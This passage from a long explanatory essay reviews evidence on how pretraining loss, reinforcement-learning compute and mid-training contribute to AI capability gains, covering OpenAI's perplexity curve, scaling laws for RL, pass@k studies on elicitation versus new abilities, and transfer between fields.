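One reason to be careful with the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer while GPT-4o used a newer one, o200k. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose a passage of code has a total loss of 20. If one tokenizer splits it into 25 tokens, the average is 0.80. If a tokenizer with longer tokens splits it into 20, an equally good model scores 1.00. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the curve hides some progress in pretraining around 2024, and post-training deserves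 a little less of the credit.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out text. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubtful. Pretraining may still have improved even if the loss is flat, because a company can use better methods to reach the same loss with less compute and use the compute it saves for reinforcement learning. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether that happened.

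These measurement problems are too small to account for a 22-point difference. The tokenizer concern does not apply to the comparison if GPT-4o and o3 shared a tokenizer, as models built so close together normally would.

### Loss falls quickly in 2026, but the index keeps its pace

The flat stretch ended early in 2026. In their analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and put the break in February. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, it would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, about 1.5 times the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open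 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks mundane causes explain most of the break. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem with a model codenamed Spud, finished around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company in that position could apply its accumulated improvements and unused computing power in quick succession. Gw calls this the explanation to beat but doesn't claim to have proved it. Anthropic's data fit it fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies use different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are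 comparable.

Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break in 2026, although one would expect benchmark scores to speed up if base models improved this quickly. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use extra output tokens to improve their answers. The benchmarks behind both indices let a model write at length, so a model can score higher by using tokens better, even if its base model hasn't improved. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way until 2025 and more through pretraining since. METR presents the note as unfinished work.

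Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reaches a compatible conclusion in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan observed that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on measures such as ECI with almost no change in loss. Kaplan was replying to an OpenAI proposal that companies limit how far they let loss fall, and Anthropic has an interest in which limits the industry adopts. The observation is nonetheless consistent with OpenAI's own history.

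### Half the pace in open models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little for anyone outside to separate the two sources of progress. Models with downloadable weights allow a more direct test, because a researcher can run the base model on any text and compare it with the finished product. In November 2026 Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula:

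ECI = a + b · L + c · t

L is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and t is the finished model's release date in years. The constants a, b and c come from the fit. The relevant one here is c, which estimates how much a model's score rises per year when L stays the same. Ivanov found c = 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' scores.

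For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method to the best open-weight models of the reasoning era and found that they gained 13.3 points a year. Dividing the one by the other gives

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 0.52

At a fixed loss, open models improved about 52% as fast as the open frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. A developer that kept a base model of constant quality and adopted each year's post-training would therefore have gained about half as much as the leading open models.

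The analysis also addresses an objection to OpenAI's test. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so a test made of code could exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov measured perplexity separately on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all of it newer than the models' training data. Scores on the three correlated strongly, and the headline figure hardly changed. This makes the choice of code seem a less serious problem, though OpenAI's private codebase could still be unusual.

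The 52% is a ratio of two rates, but the numerator describes the average of 19 models and the denominator only the best, so it doesn't divide frontier progress into a pretraining half and a post-training half. The constant c captures everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, which includes better fine-tuning data and longer reasoning at inference time as well as reinforcement learning. Because the fit is linear in t, it assumes a constant yearly gain and could not reveal a slowdown.

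Ivanov says it is far from certain that the figure holds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers of open models can train on solutions written by stronger models, as the Olmo team did with Qwen3, which raises their scores without any discovery of their own. The company with the best model has no stronger model to copy, so its post-training might add less. But the leading companies also spend far more on reinforcement learning, so their post-training might add more. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 suggests a share well above half, and its record in 2026 suggests a smaller one.

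Ivanov shows in a footnote that loss and capability can be only loosely connected. A hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other respect. The example explains why two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in capability.

### A lasting change of pace or a single boost?

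A gain of 22 points in a year could mean that post-training has become a steady source of progress, or that it gave developers a large one-time gain. The index began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to roughly when the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that several changes came within the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning, more computing at the time of use, and models that write out their reasoning. Timing alone can't show how much each change contributed to the acceleration.

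One of the four measures in that second article, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives the model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The size of the gain therefore depends on the test, and an index built from popular benchmarks may overstate the gain for unusual work.

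*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement on ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI helping with AI research. Nostalgebraist suggests it could simply be the same speed-up from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. If so, each company's pace doubled once, and the industry did not speed up twice.

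A doubled pace that persists adds more than a single jump, but it may have persisted only because the budget for reinforcement learning was growing from almost nothing. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong post, makes this argument about a different measure, the length of tasks that models can complete. It suggests that the acceleration came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. Once it has caught up, the growth would have to slow, and the lasting effect would be to bring the older trend forward by less than a year.

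### A power law and a curve with a ceiling

How much more a developer can expect from further spending depends on the shape of the curve that relates computing to results. In pretraining researchers usually fit a power law. The Chinchilla formula in the previous section takes this form when a developer divides each budget optimally between parameters and data:

loss = E + k · C^(−γ)

C is the amount of computing, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and k is a constant. The exponent γ equals αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.15 with Chinchilla's values for α and β. Returns therefore diminish at a steady, predictable rate, with each hundredfold increase in computing cutting the removable loss roughly in half.

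For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fits better:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) · 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems after training with an amount of computing C, and R₀ is the share before training. A is the ceiling that R approaches as computing grows. C_mid is the amount of computing that yields half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 21%, has a ceiling of 61%, and has B equal to 1. At C_mid it succeeds 41% of the time. Ten times as much computing brings it to about 57%, and ten times as much again brings it to a little under 61%. The last tenfold increase uses far more computing than all the training before it and adds about three points.

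The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of its experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The team set aside 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. It fitted the curve to the early part of a run, then continued the run to see whether the prediction held. In the longest run, it used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the result at 100,000, and the model's results closely followed the predicted curve.

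Different training recipes had different ceilings, and some that looked better at small budgets turned out worse at large ones. Many common adjustments, such as the order of the problems or the way of averaging the loss, only changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. For example, reinforcement learning systems use one program to write attempts and another to update the model, and small rounding differences between the two disturb the training. When the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61% without any new learning method. A measured ceiling is therefore the limit of one recipe, and the base model may well be able to improve further with a different one.

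The model's size matters too. Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 4 with 16 expert sub-networks, only some of which process each token. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The two formulas describe different quantities, so they alone don't show that pretraining keeps improving a model while reinforcement learning stops. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten, as would a base model's score on a fixed exam. The reinforcement learning formula also holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Developers keep adding new and harder problems, and each new set can start a new curve. It is more telling that the best recipe levelled off at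 61% on problems of the same kind as those used in training, since repeating the same problems for longer would not have taught that model to solve the rest.

Later work supports this picture but weakens confidence in long extrapolations. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive two approximate laws from a simplified mathematical model of training. Performance approaches a ceiling under one law and rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing under the other. They found that the accuracy of such forecasts depends on the training mix and the test's field. The two curves look almost the same near the middle of a run, so a developer who sees a straight line on a logarithmic chart can't yet tell how far away the ceiling is. Machine Heart's *Unveiling a Predictive Scaling Law for Reinforcement Learning Fine‑Tuning of Large Models* describes a study that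 fitted a power law instead, but learning efficiency levelled off there too.

### Ord's million-fold estimate

Ord tries to estimate how much more reinforcement learning the next big gain would take. The estimate starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times more computing to answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

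OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold. Ord found the same relationship between training and token use when comparing finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same results with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of the tokens that o3 did, which is consistent with another tenfold increase, though OpenAI has not confirmed that number.

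The next step converts these figures into the familiar leaps between GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two earlier studies which found that it takes roughly 1,000 times more computing at the time of use to match such a leap. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, so

100× pretraining ≈ 10³× inference ≈ 10⁶× reinforcement learning

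Ord attributes the poor exchange rate partly to how little information reinforcement learning provides. Every token of text corrects the model in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that pretraining provides more than 10,000 times as much information per unit of computing.

This inefficiency hardly mattered at first. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used only 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining. If a developer goes from spending 1% of the pretraining budget on reinforcement learning to spending 10%, its total bill grows by less than a tenth. Once the two budgets are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost in proportion to spending on reinforcement learning. Ord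 believed that xAI had made the two budgets equal with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that the other leading companies were close to doing so. By then reinforcement learning had grown about a million-fold, while the total cost had at most doubled. Another million-fold increase would take five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning, from tenfold or hundredfold increases, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

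The million is a rough estimate. One of the two studies behind the conversion used board games, which may be a poor guide to language models. The calculation also magnifies errors in the conversion. If matching a GPT generation took 100 times more inference instead of 1,000 times, the estimate for reinforcement learning would fall from a million to 10,000. The slope also comes from only one competition and one company's methods.

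A year later, the forecast looks right about cost. SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures Lambert reproduced, that post-training at OpenAI and Anthropic now takes about eight times as much computing as pretraining. The estimate is partly a projection and covers more than reinforcement learning, but the companies do seem to have raised post-training to the level of pretraining and then paid for roughly another factor of ten. Nobody has published a run close to another factor of a million, so the forecast's own estimate remains untested.

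There is also some sign that post-training was adding less at OpenAI before its base models improved again. OpenAI's score rose by 22 points in the roughly eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, but by only 3 points in the next eight months, reaching 152 with GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5.2's base model was still not much better than GPT-4. The slowdown could be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157 and the scores may come from different editions of the index. The 2026 scores are at least consistent with a slowdown. If post-training had kept adding as much as before while pretraining accelerated sevenfold, the index would probably have started rising faster. It stayed on its old trend, as it would have if gains from pretraining had replaced shrinking gains from post-training.

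Ord's wider conclusion has held up less well. Ord assumed that progress in pretraining had stalled and warned that developers might be losing the ability to turn more computing into more intelligence. Three months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's loss began its steepest recorded fall. This also affects the million-fold estimate for reinforcement learning, which comes from models whose base had barely improved since 2023. If better pretraining reduces the computing that reinforcement learning needs, as a larger model did for Khatri and colleagues, each hour of reinforcement learning improves a 2026 base model more than it improved the models Ord measured.

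## Does post-training create abilities or bring out ones already there?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things its base model could already do sometimes. In small, controlled experiments, it has also produced solutions that the base model practically never found, but only when the base model had the component skills and the practice problems were slightly beyond its reach. This matters for the last-step claim because if reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the model already has, no number of practice tasks will take it beyond what pretraining gave it. Training could take the model further if reinforcement learning can combine old abilities into new ones and then build on those.

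### What one update can reinforce

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning fit a model to a fixed collection of text from outside, while reinforcement learning works on text the model has just written, as *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains. Suppose the task is again to count the divisors of 360. The model usually lists them one by one and misses a few, but in 2 of every 100 attempts it uses the prime factors and gets 24. In one round of RLVR, the model writes 16 attempts, and the trainer scores each against the group's average. If only one is right, it scores +3.9 and each wrong one scores −0.26. The parameters then move in the direction

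Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log p(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is one of the 16 attempts, Aᵢ is its score, and ∇ log p(yᵢ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that attempt more probable. A negative score reverses the direction. Most versions also stop adjusting a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, so one lucky attempt can't change the model too much.

Every term in the sum belongs to an attempt that the model wrote. A better solution that it never wrote adds nothing, so its probability can change only as a side effect of updates to the parameters that all solutions share. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 16 contains at least one correct attempt 28% of the time. At one in 10,000, the trainer would have to present the problem about 600 times to see one success. A group in which every attempt is right provides no training signal either, since no attempt differs from the average.

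This can make learning abrupt. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with three researchers, including Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the discussion by 张, O'Neill said that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, while the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly. Part of the explanation is that as the success rate rises, more groups contain a success to learn from, so each gain speeds up the next. Only 8% of groups contain one at a success rate of 0.5%, but 81% do at 10%.

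Reinforcement learning does not always need a good starting point. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Every game of Go has a winner, so even random play gives the program something to learn from. But a language model that started by producing random tokens would almost never write a valid proof, so it would get almost no reward. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that this is why developers always begin reinforcement learning from a pretrained model.

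### Giving the base model more tries

To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers let the base model try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 0.02, the base model in the divisor example succeeds 2% of the time in one try, 18% in ten and about 87% in a hundred. Suppose training raises p to 0.9. Pass@1 leaps from 2% to 90%, but pass@100 rises only from 87% to almost 100%. The model now uses prime factors nearly every time, but it knew the method before.

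A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, and a trained model's average can fall below the base model's as k grows. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. Training raises that chance to 90% on eight of them but, as a side effect, lowers it to zero on the other two. On the first attempt, the trained model averages 72% and the base model 2%. But the trained model can never solve more than eight of the problems, and the base model overtakes it at 80 attempts.

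Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in real models. They compared open base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. One trained model led by nearly 30% at k = 1 and still lost its lead as k increased. The team found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures. During one training run they tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

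A high pass@k can come from lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 63% of the questions right at least once in 1,000 tries. The programming results don't have this problem, because passing a set of software tests by luck is nearly impossible. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, had 25 questions that the base model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning throughout. The same was true of 23 of the 25 questions that the trained model rarely solved. The numbers for AIME were smaller, but most of the rare successes there also came from correct reasoning.

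The team also found that the base model could solve almost every AIME problem the trained model could. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most typical solutions, although this test used only two problems.

Learning from a stronger model gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 scored well above its base model across the whole range of k. Imitation can therefore add solutions that the student would not have found, while the reinforcement learning runs in this study apparently did not.

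These runs were small, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. They suggested longer training, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction. Commercial developers have since greatly expanded both training budgets and interactive environments. The programming experiments also started from models that had already learned to follow instructions or to imitate R1's reasoning, so these were not strictly base models.

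The study also suggests that elicitation alone can improve performance substantially. For each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The trained models' pass@1 could therefore have risen by another 40 points without their solving any problem that the base model couldn't already solve within 256 attempts.

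### Problems just beyond the base model's reach

Other experiments did find new abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) report in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, improved models on synthetic reasoning tasks that their base models did badly on. The team suspected that the findings conflicted because the experiments had tested different kinds of problem. This is hard to check in ordinary models because researchers don't know exactly what was in the pretraining text, so the team trained its own models from scratch on text it had generated.

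The text consisted of arithmetic word problems whose difficulty depended on the number of operations in the solution. The team pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained copies of it with reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

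| Test problems | Base model, given 128 tries | Effect of practice at 11–14 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves almost all | Pass@1 rises, pass@128 does not |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Pass@128 rises |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Pass@128 rises |

The top row agrees with Yue and colleagues, who tested on mathematics and programming, two subjects that pretraining covers heavily. The bottom row is the best evidence for new ability, because the model had almost never solved these problems in 128 tries and didn't practise on them. Training reinforced only the solutions it had managed to write, which had 11 to 14 operations, but the change in its parameters also helped it write longer ones. So a model can learn to write solutions it never sampled, if they are close enough to ones it did sample. Pass@128 rose by as much as 42% when the practice problems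 were well chosen, but there was no gain when they were too easy or too hard.

Zhang and colleagues recommend training the model on problems that it fails on the first try but solves within k tries, and selecting new problems as it improves. Problems that were once too hard would then become suitable for training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training on a graded series of tasks can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

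Another experiment tested how much the base model has to know already. The same calculation can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or about teachers in a school. The team pretrained models on easy and hard problems with one kind of story, and on only the simplest problems with another. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining text or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skill over to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems of that kind. Its solutions to hard problems often had a different structure from those it had seen with the first kind, so it wasn't just copying them with new nouns.

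These are tiny models in an artificial world, and each extra step adds one more arithmetic operation. The results show that reinforcement learning can extend a procedure and apply it in a new setting. They give no reason to think it can supply an idea entirely missing from pretraining, and the 0.1% result suggests that it often can't.

### A scaling law for both stages

If reinforcement learning depends on the base model this much, a developer should be able to predict its results from pretraining. Shen and colleagues tested this with chess, where they could check every move and afford to repeat the whole training process many times. They pretrained networks with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on games that people had played online. They then taught them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally they gave the networks reinforcement learning on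 chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move in the solution was right. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they derived a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles that the model solves on the first try, and C is the amount of computing spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOPs. The function f converts the pretraining loss L into the score at that reference amount. The function g gives the number of points the model gains each time C grows tenfold, and it depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T. Suppose one model scores 40% at the reference amount and gains 6 points per tenfold increase, while a better-pretrained model scores 50% and gains 8. With a tenth of the reference amount, they would score 34% and 42%, so the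 better-pretrained model's lead would grow from 8 points to 10 as C rose to the reference amount.

At a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the order of the final scores, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. The formula describes only the nearly straight middle of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found, so it can't show where scores level off. The runs with 20-million-parameter models were long enough to estimate that ceiling, which also depended on pretraining loss. The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics text.

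A developer still has reason to spend part of the budget on reinforcement learning. The share that gave the best first-try accuracy on the puzzles rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. But reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16 in the larger models and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining often raised it further.

Shen and colleagues also used chess to track how training changed the probability of individual moves. If training only sharpened the model's existing preferences, it would raise every move's probability to the same power, then rescale the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%, which widens the gaps but keeps the order. The researchers found that no single power described the changes well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that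 the model already preferred. On hard ones, it often lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which sharpening cannot do. It also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly rose.

Shen and colleagues count the lifted moves as discoveries, but by the standard of Yue and colleagues, many of them would count as elicited. A model that plays a move 4% of the time has a 98% chance of playing it at least once in 100 tries. The two groups disagree less about what training does than about how rare a solution must be before it counts as new. Neither can require a probability of zero, because a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability.

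### Does the intelligence come from pretraining?

OpenAI's Pachocki sees the later stages of training as mostly harnessing what pretraining has learned. Pachocki treats predicting text as equivalent to compressing it. A better predictor produces a smaller file, because a token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, while one that it gave 1/8 takes three. Pachocki writes that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression", in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind*, which recalls OpenAI's first promising results in mid-2023, similarly describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought".

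This was not always the common view at OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder who took part in Patel's discussion, remembers an early intuition there that next-token prediction would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the loss that noise would drown them out. In 张's account, Schulman says that prediction turned out to work anyway.

The replies to Pachocki mostly concern what loss leaves out. Mowshowitz objects on Don't Worry About the Vase that loss misses "at least half the picture". Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, which suggests that it does more than unlock existing abilities. A commenter on Davidmanheim's post asks whether OpenAI's proposed limits on loss would leave all post-training unrestricted. Ivanov concludes from the results for open models that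 a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if those results hold for the leading companies.

These replies give good reasons not to rely on loss alone as a safety limit, but they don't refute Pachocki's account of where the ability comes from. A base model can contain a great deal of ability that nobody has yet brought out, like the 40-point reserve that Yue and colleagues measured, and better post-training could keep bringing it out for years while the loss stayed flat. The chess experiments support Pachocki's account more directly, since pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning and, in the smallest models compared, the ceiling.

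The word problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved in 128 tries, are evidence against a strict version of the view. The theory is also incomplete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Until someone can make such predictions, a developer may know that a better base model will do more without knowing which capabilities it will gain.

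### What mid-training adds first

A model usually goes through mid-training before reinforcement learning, and this earlier stage may account for much of its final ability. Beren Millidge, the third researcher in Patel's discussion and chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, considers mid-training badly underrated. According to 张, Millidge estimates that mid-training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to the final reinforcement learning checkpoint, so reinforcement learning refines a model that can already reason. The 80% figure is informal and would vary by task, but several experiments support the general point.

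Zhang and colleagues found that, on an equal computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Using a fifth of the budget for reinforcement learning and the rest for mid-training gave the best first-try accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while heavier reinforcement learning worked better on the longest problems. The researchers also discuss why Qwen models respond much better to reinforcement learning than Meta's Llama models do. Mid-training is a possible explanation, because Llama models that had received mid-training on structured reasoning reached results comparable to Qwen's.

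Millidge also explains why reinforcement learning can still add something after so much imitation. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model match every token of a worked solution, including arbitrary choices of wording, which outweigh the few tokens that matter. Reinforcement learning gives the model only one bit per attempt, whether the answer was right, but that is what the developer cares about. Toby Ord cites the same single bit as the reason reinforcement learning uses so much computing. Both can be right, since a model may learn little from each attempt and still learn the right thing.

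Crediting mid-training doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates abilities, because much of the synthetic reasoning used in mid-training comes from models already trained with reinforcement learning. A new model that imitates those traces starts with skills an older model acquired through practice. A test that compares the new model before and after its own reinforcement learning will then count those skills as already there. Microsoft AI (2026) tried to avoid this with MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it built from scratch on the principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them from another model. The company designed its reinforcement learning to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps, and reports results competitive with similar-sized models in science and programming. Sustained improvement of this kind shows that reinforcement learning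 can improve a model substantially without reasoning traces from other models, though pass@1 alone can't show how much of the gain came from new abilities.

### Less variety

A fall in pass@k at large k means that the model no longer uses some approaches that used to work. Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, sees the same loss of variety in fiction. 张 reports him as saying that models reuse the same themes and character names after reinforcement learning. Schulman also worries about a monoculture, because many developers of open models train on the output of Anthropic's Claude and their models share its verbal habits.

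The update rule helps explain the narrowing. Suppose a model has two correct methods for a problem and uses one in 30% of its attempts and the other in 1%. A group of 16 attempts will contain the common method about five times and usually won't contain the rare one. Training makes the common method more probable, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the rare one tends to become less probable even though it works.

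Yue and colleagues tested whether making the model's choices more random would undo this. They raised the sampling temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of possible next tokens, until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They also tried 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8, which helped a little. The lost variety doesn't matter on a question with one standard solution, but it could matter a good deal in research, where the usual approaches have often failed already and finding an unusual one justifies many failed attempts.

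### Long chains of familiar steps

On long tasks, better reliability is hard to distinguish from new ability. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the whole task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 82% of the time. On short tests, this training would look like pure elicitation because each step was already well within the base model's ability, even though the base model would not have completed the whole task in any practical number of attempts.

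Many valuable results are new combinations of familiar steps. A mathematical proof can establish a new theorem using only steps that mathematicians already accept as valid. AI systems proved long-open theorems in 2026, and those results are new wherever the skills behind them came from. Under a definition of AGI based on tests or economic value, it makes no difference whether training created an ability or only made it reliable. A customer who needs 200 steps done correctly cares far more about 99.9% reliability on each step than about the origin of the ability.

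The distinction still matters for predicting what more training will do. Higher reliability can't help with a step the model never takes, and practice can't reinforce that step until the model has come close to it. The distinction also matters under Chollet's definition. If post-training only brings out a skill, the model had already learned it from an enormous amount of text, so the skill is little evidence of how quickly the model could learn something unfamiliar.

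It is uncertain whether a developer could keep extending one base model by moving the practice problems a little further each time. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the process, but their main experiments used a fixed range of practice problems for each model. Millidge expects a model trained indefinitely from the same base to level off eventually, and gives this as the reason developers go back and pretrain a new one.

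## Do skills trained in some fields carry over to others?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes a model better at programming too, and practice at programming helps with mathematics. Such practice helps much less with logic puzzles, specialist knowledge and conversation, and in some experiments it made models worse outside mathematics. The accumulation claim depends heavily on this carry-over, which researchers call transfer. Suppose the economy contains 10,000 kinds of cognitive task and developers can build training environments for 500 of them a year. Without transfer, covering every task takes twenty years. If practice at each task also brings a model up to standard on nineteen others, picked at random, then the first year's environments cover about 63% of all tasks, and three years' worth cover 95%. Transfer may also be the only way to reach tasks that nobody can build an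 environment for.

Whether a skill carries over depends on how much the new task differs from the practiced one. Practice on some algebra problems may help with other algebra problems, with a different subject such as chemistry, or with a months-long job that has no clear goal, such as starting a business. Improvement on other algebra problems is weak evidence that the practice would also help someone start a business. Most controlled experiments have used short exercises, so researchers know far more about transfer between school subjects than about transfer to open-ended work.

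### Training on one subject and testing on another

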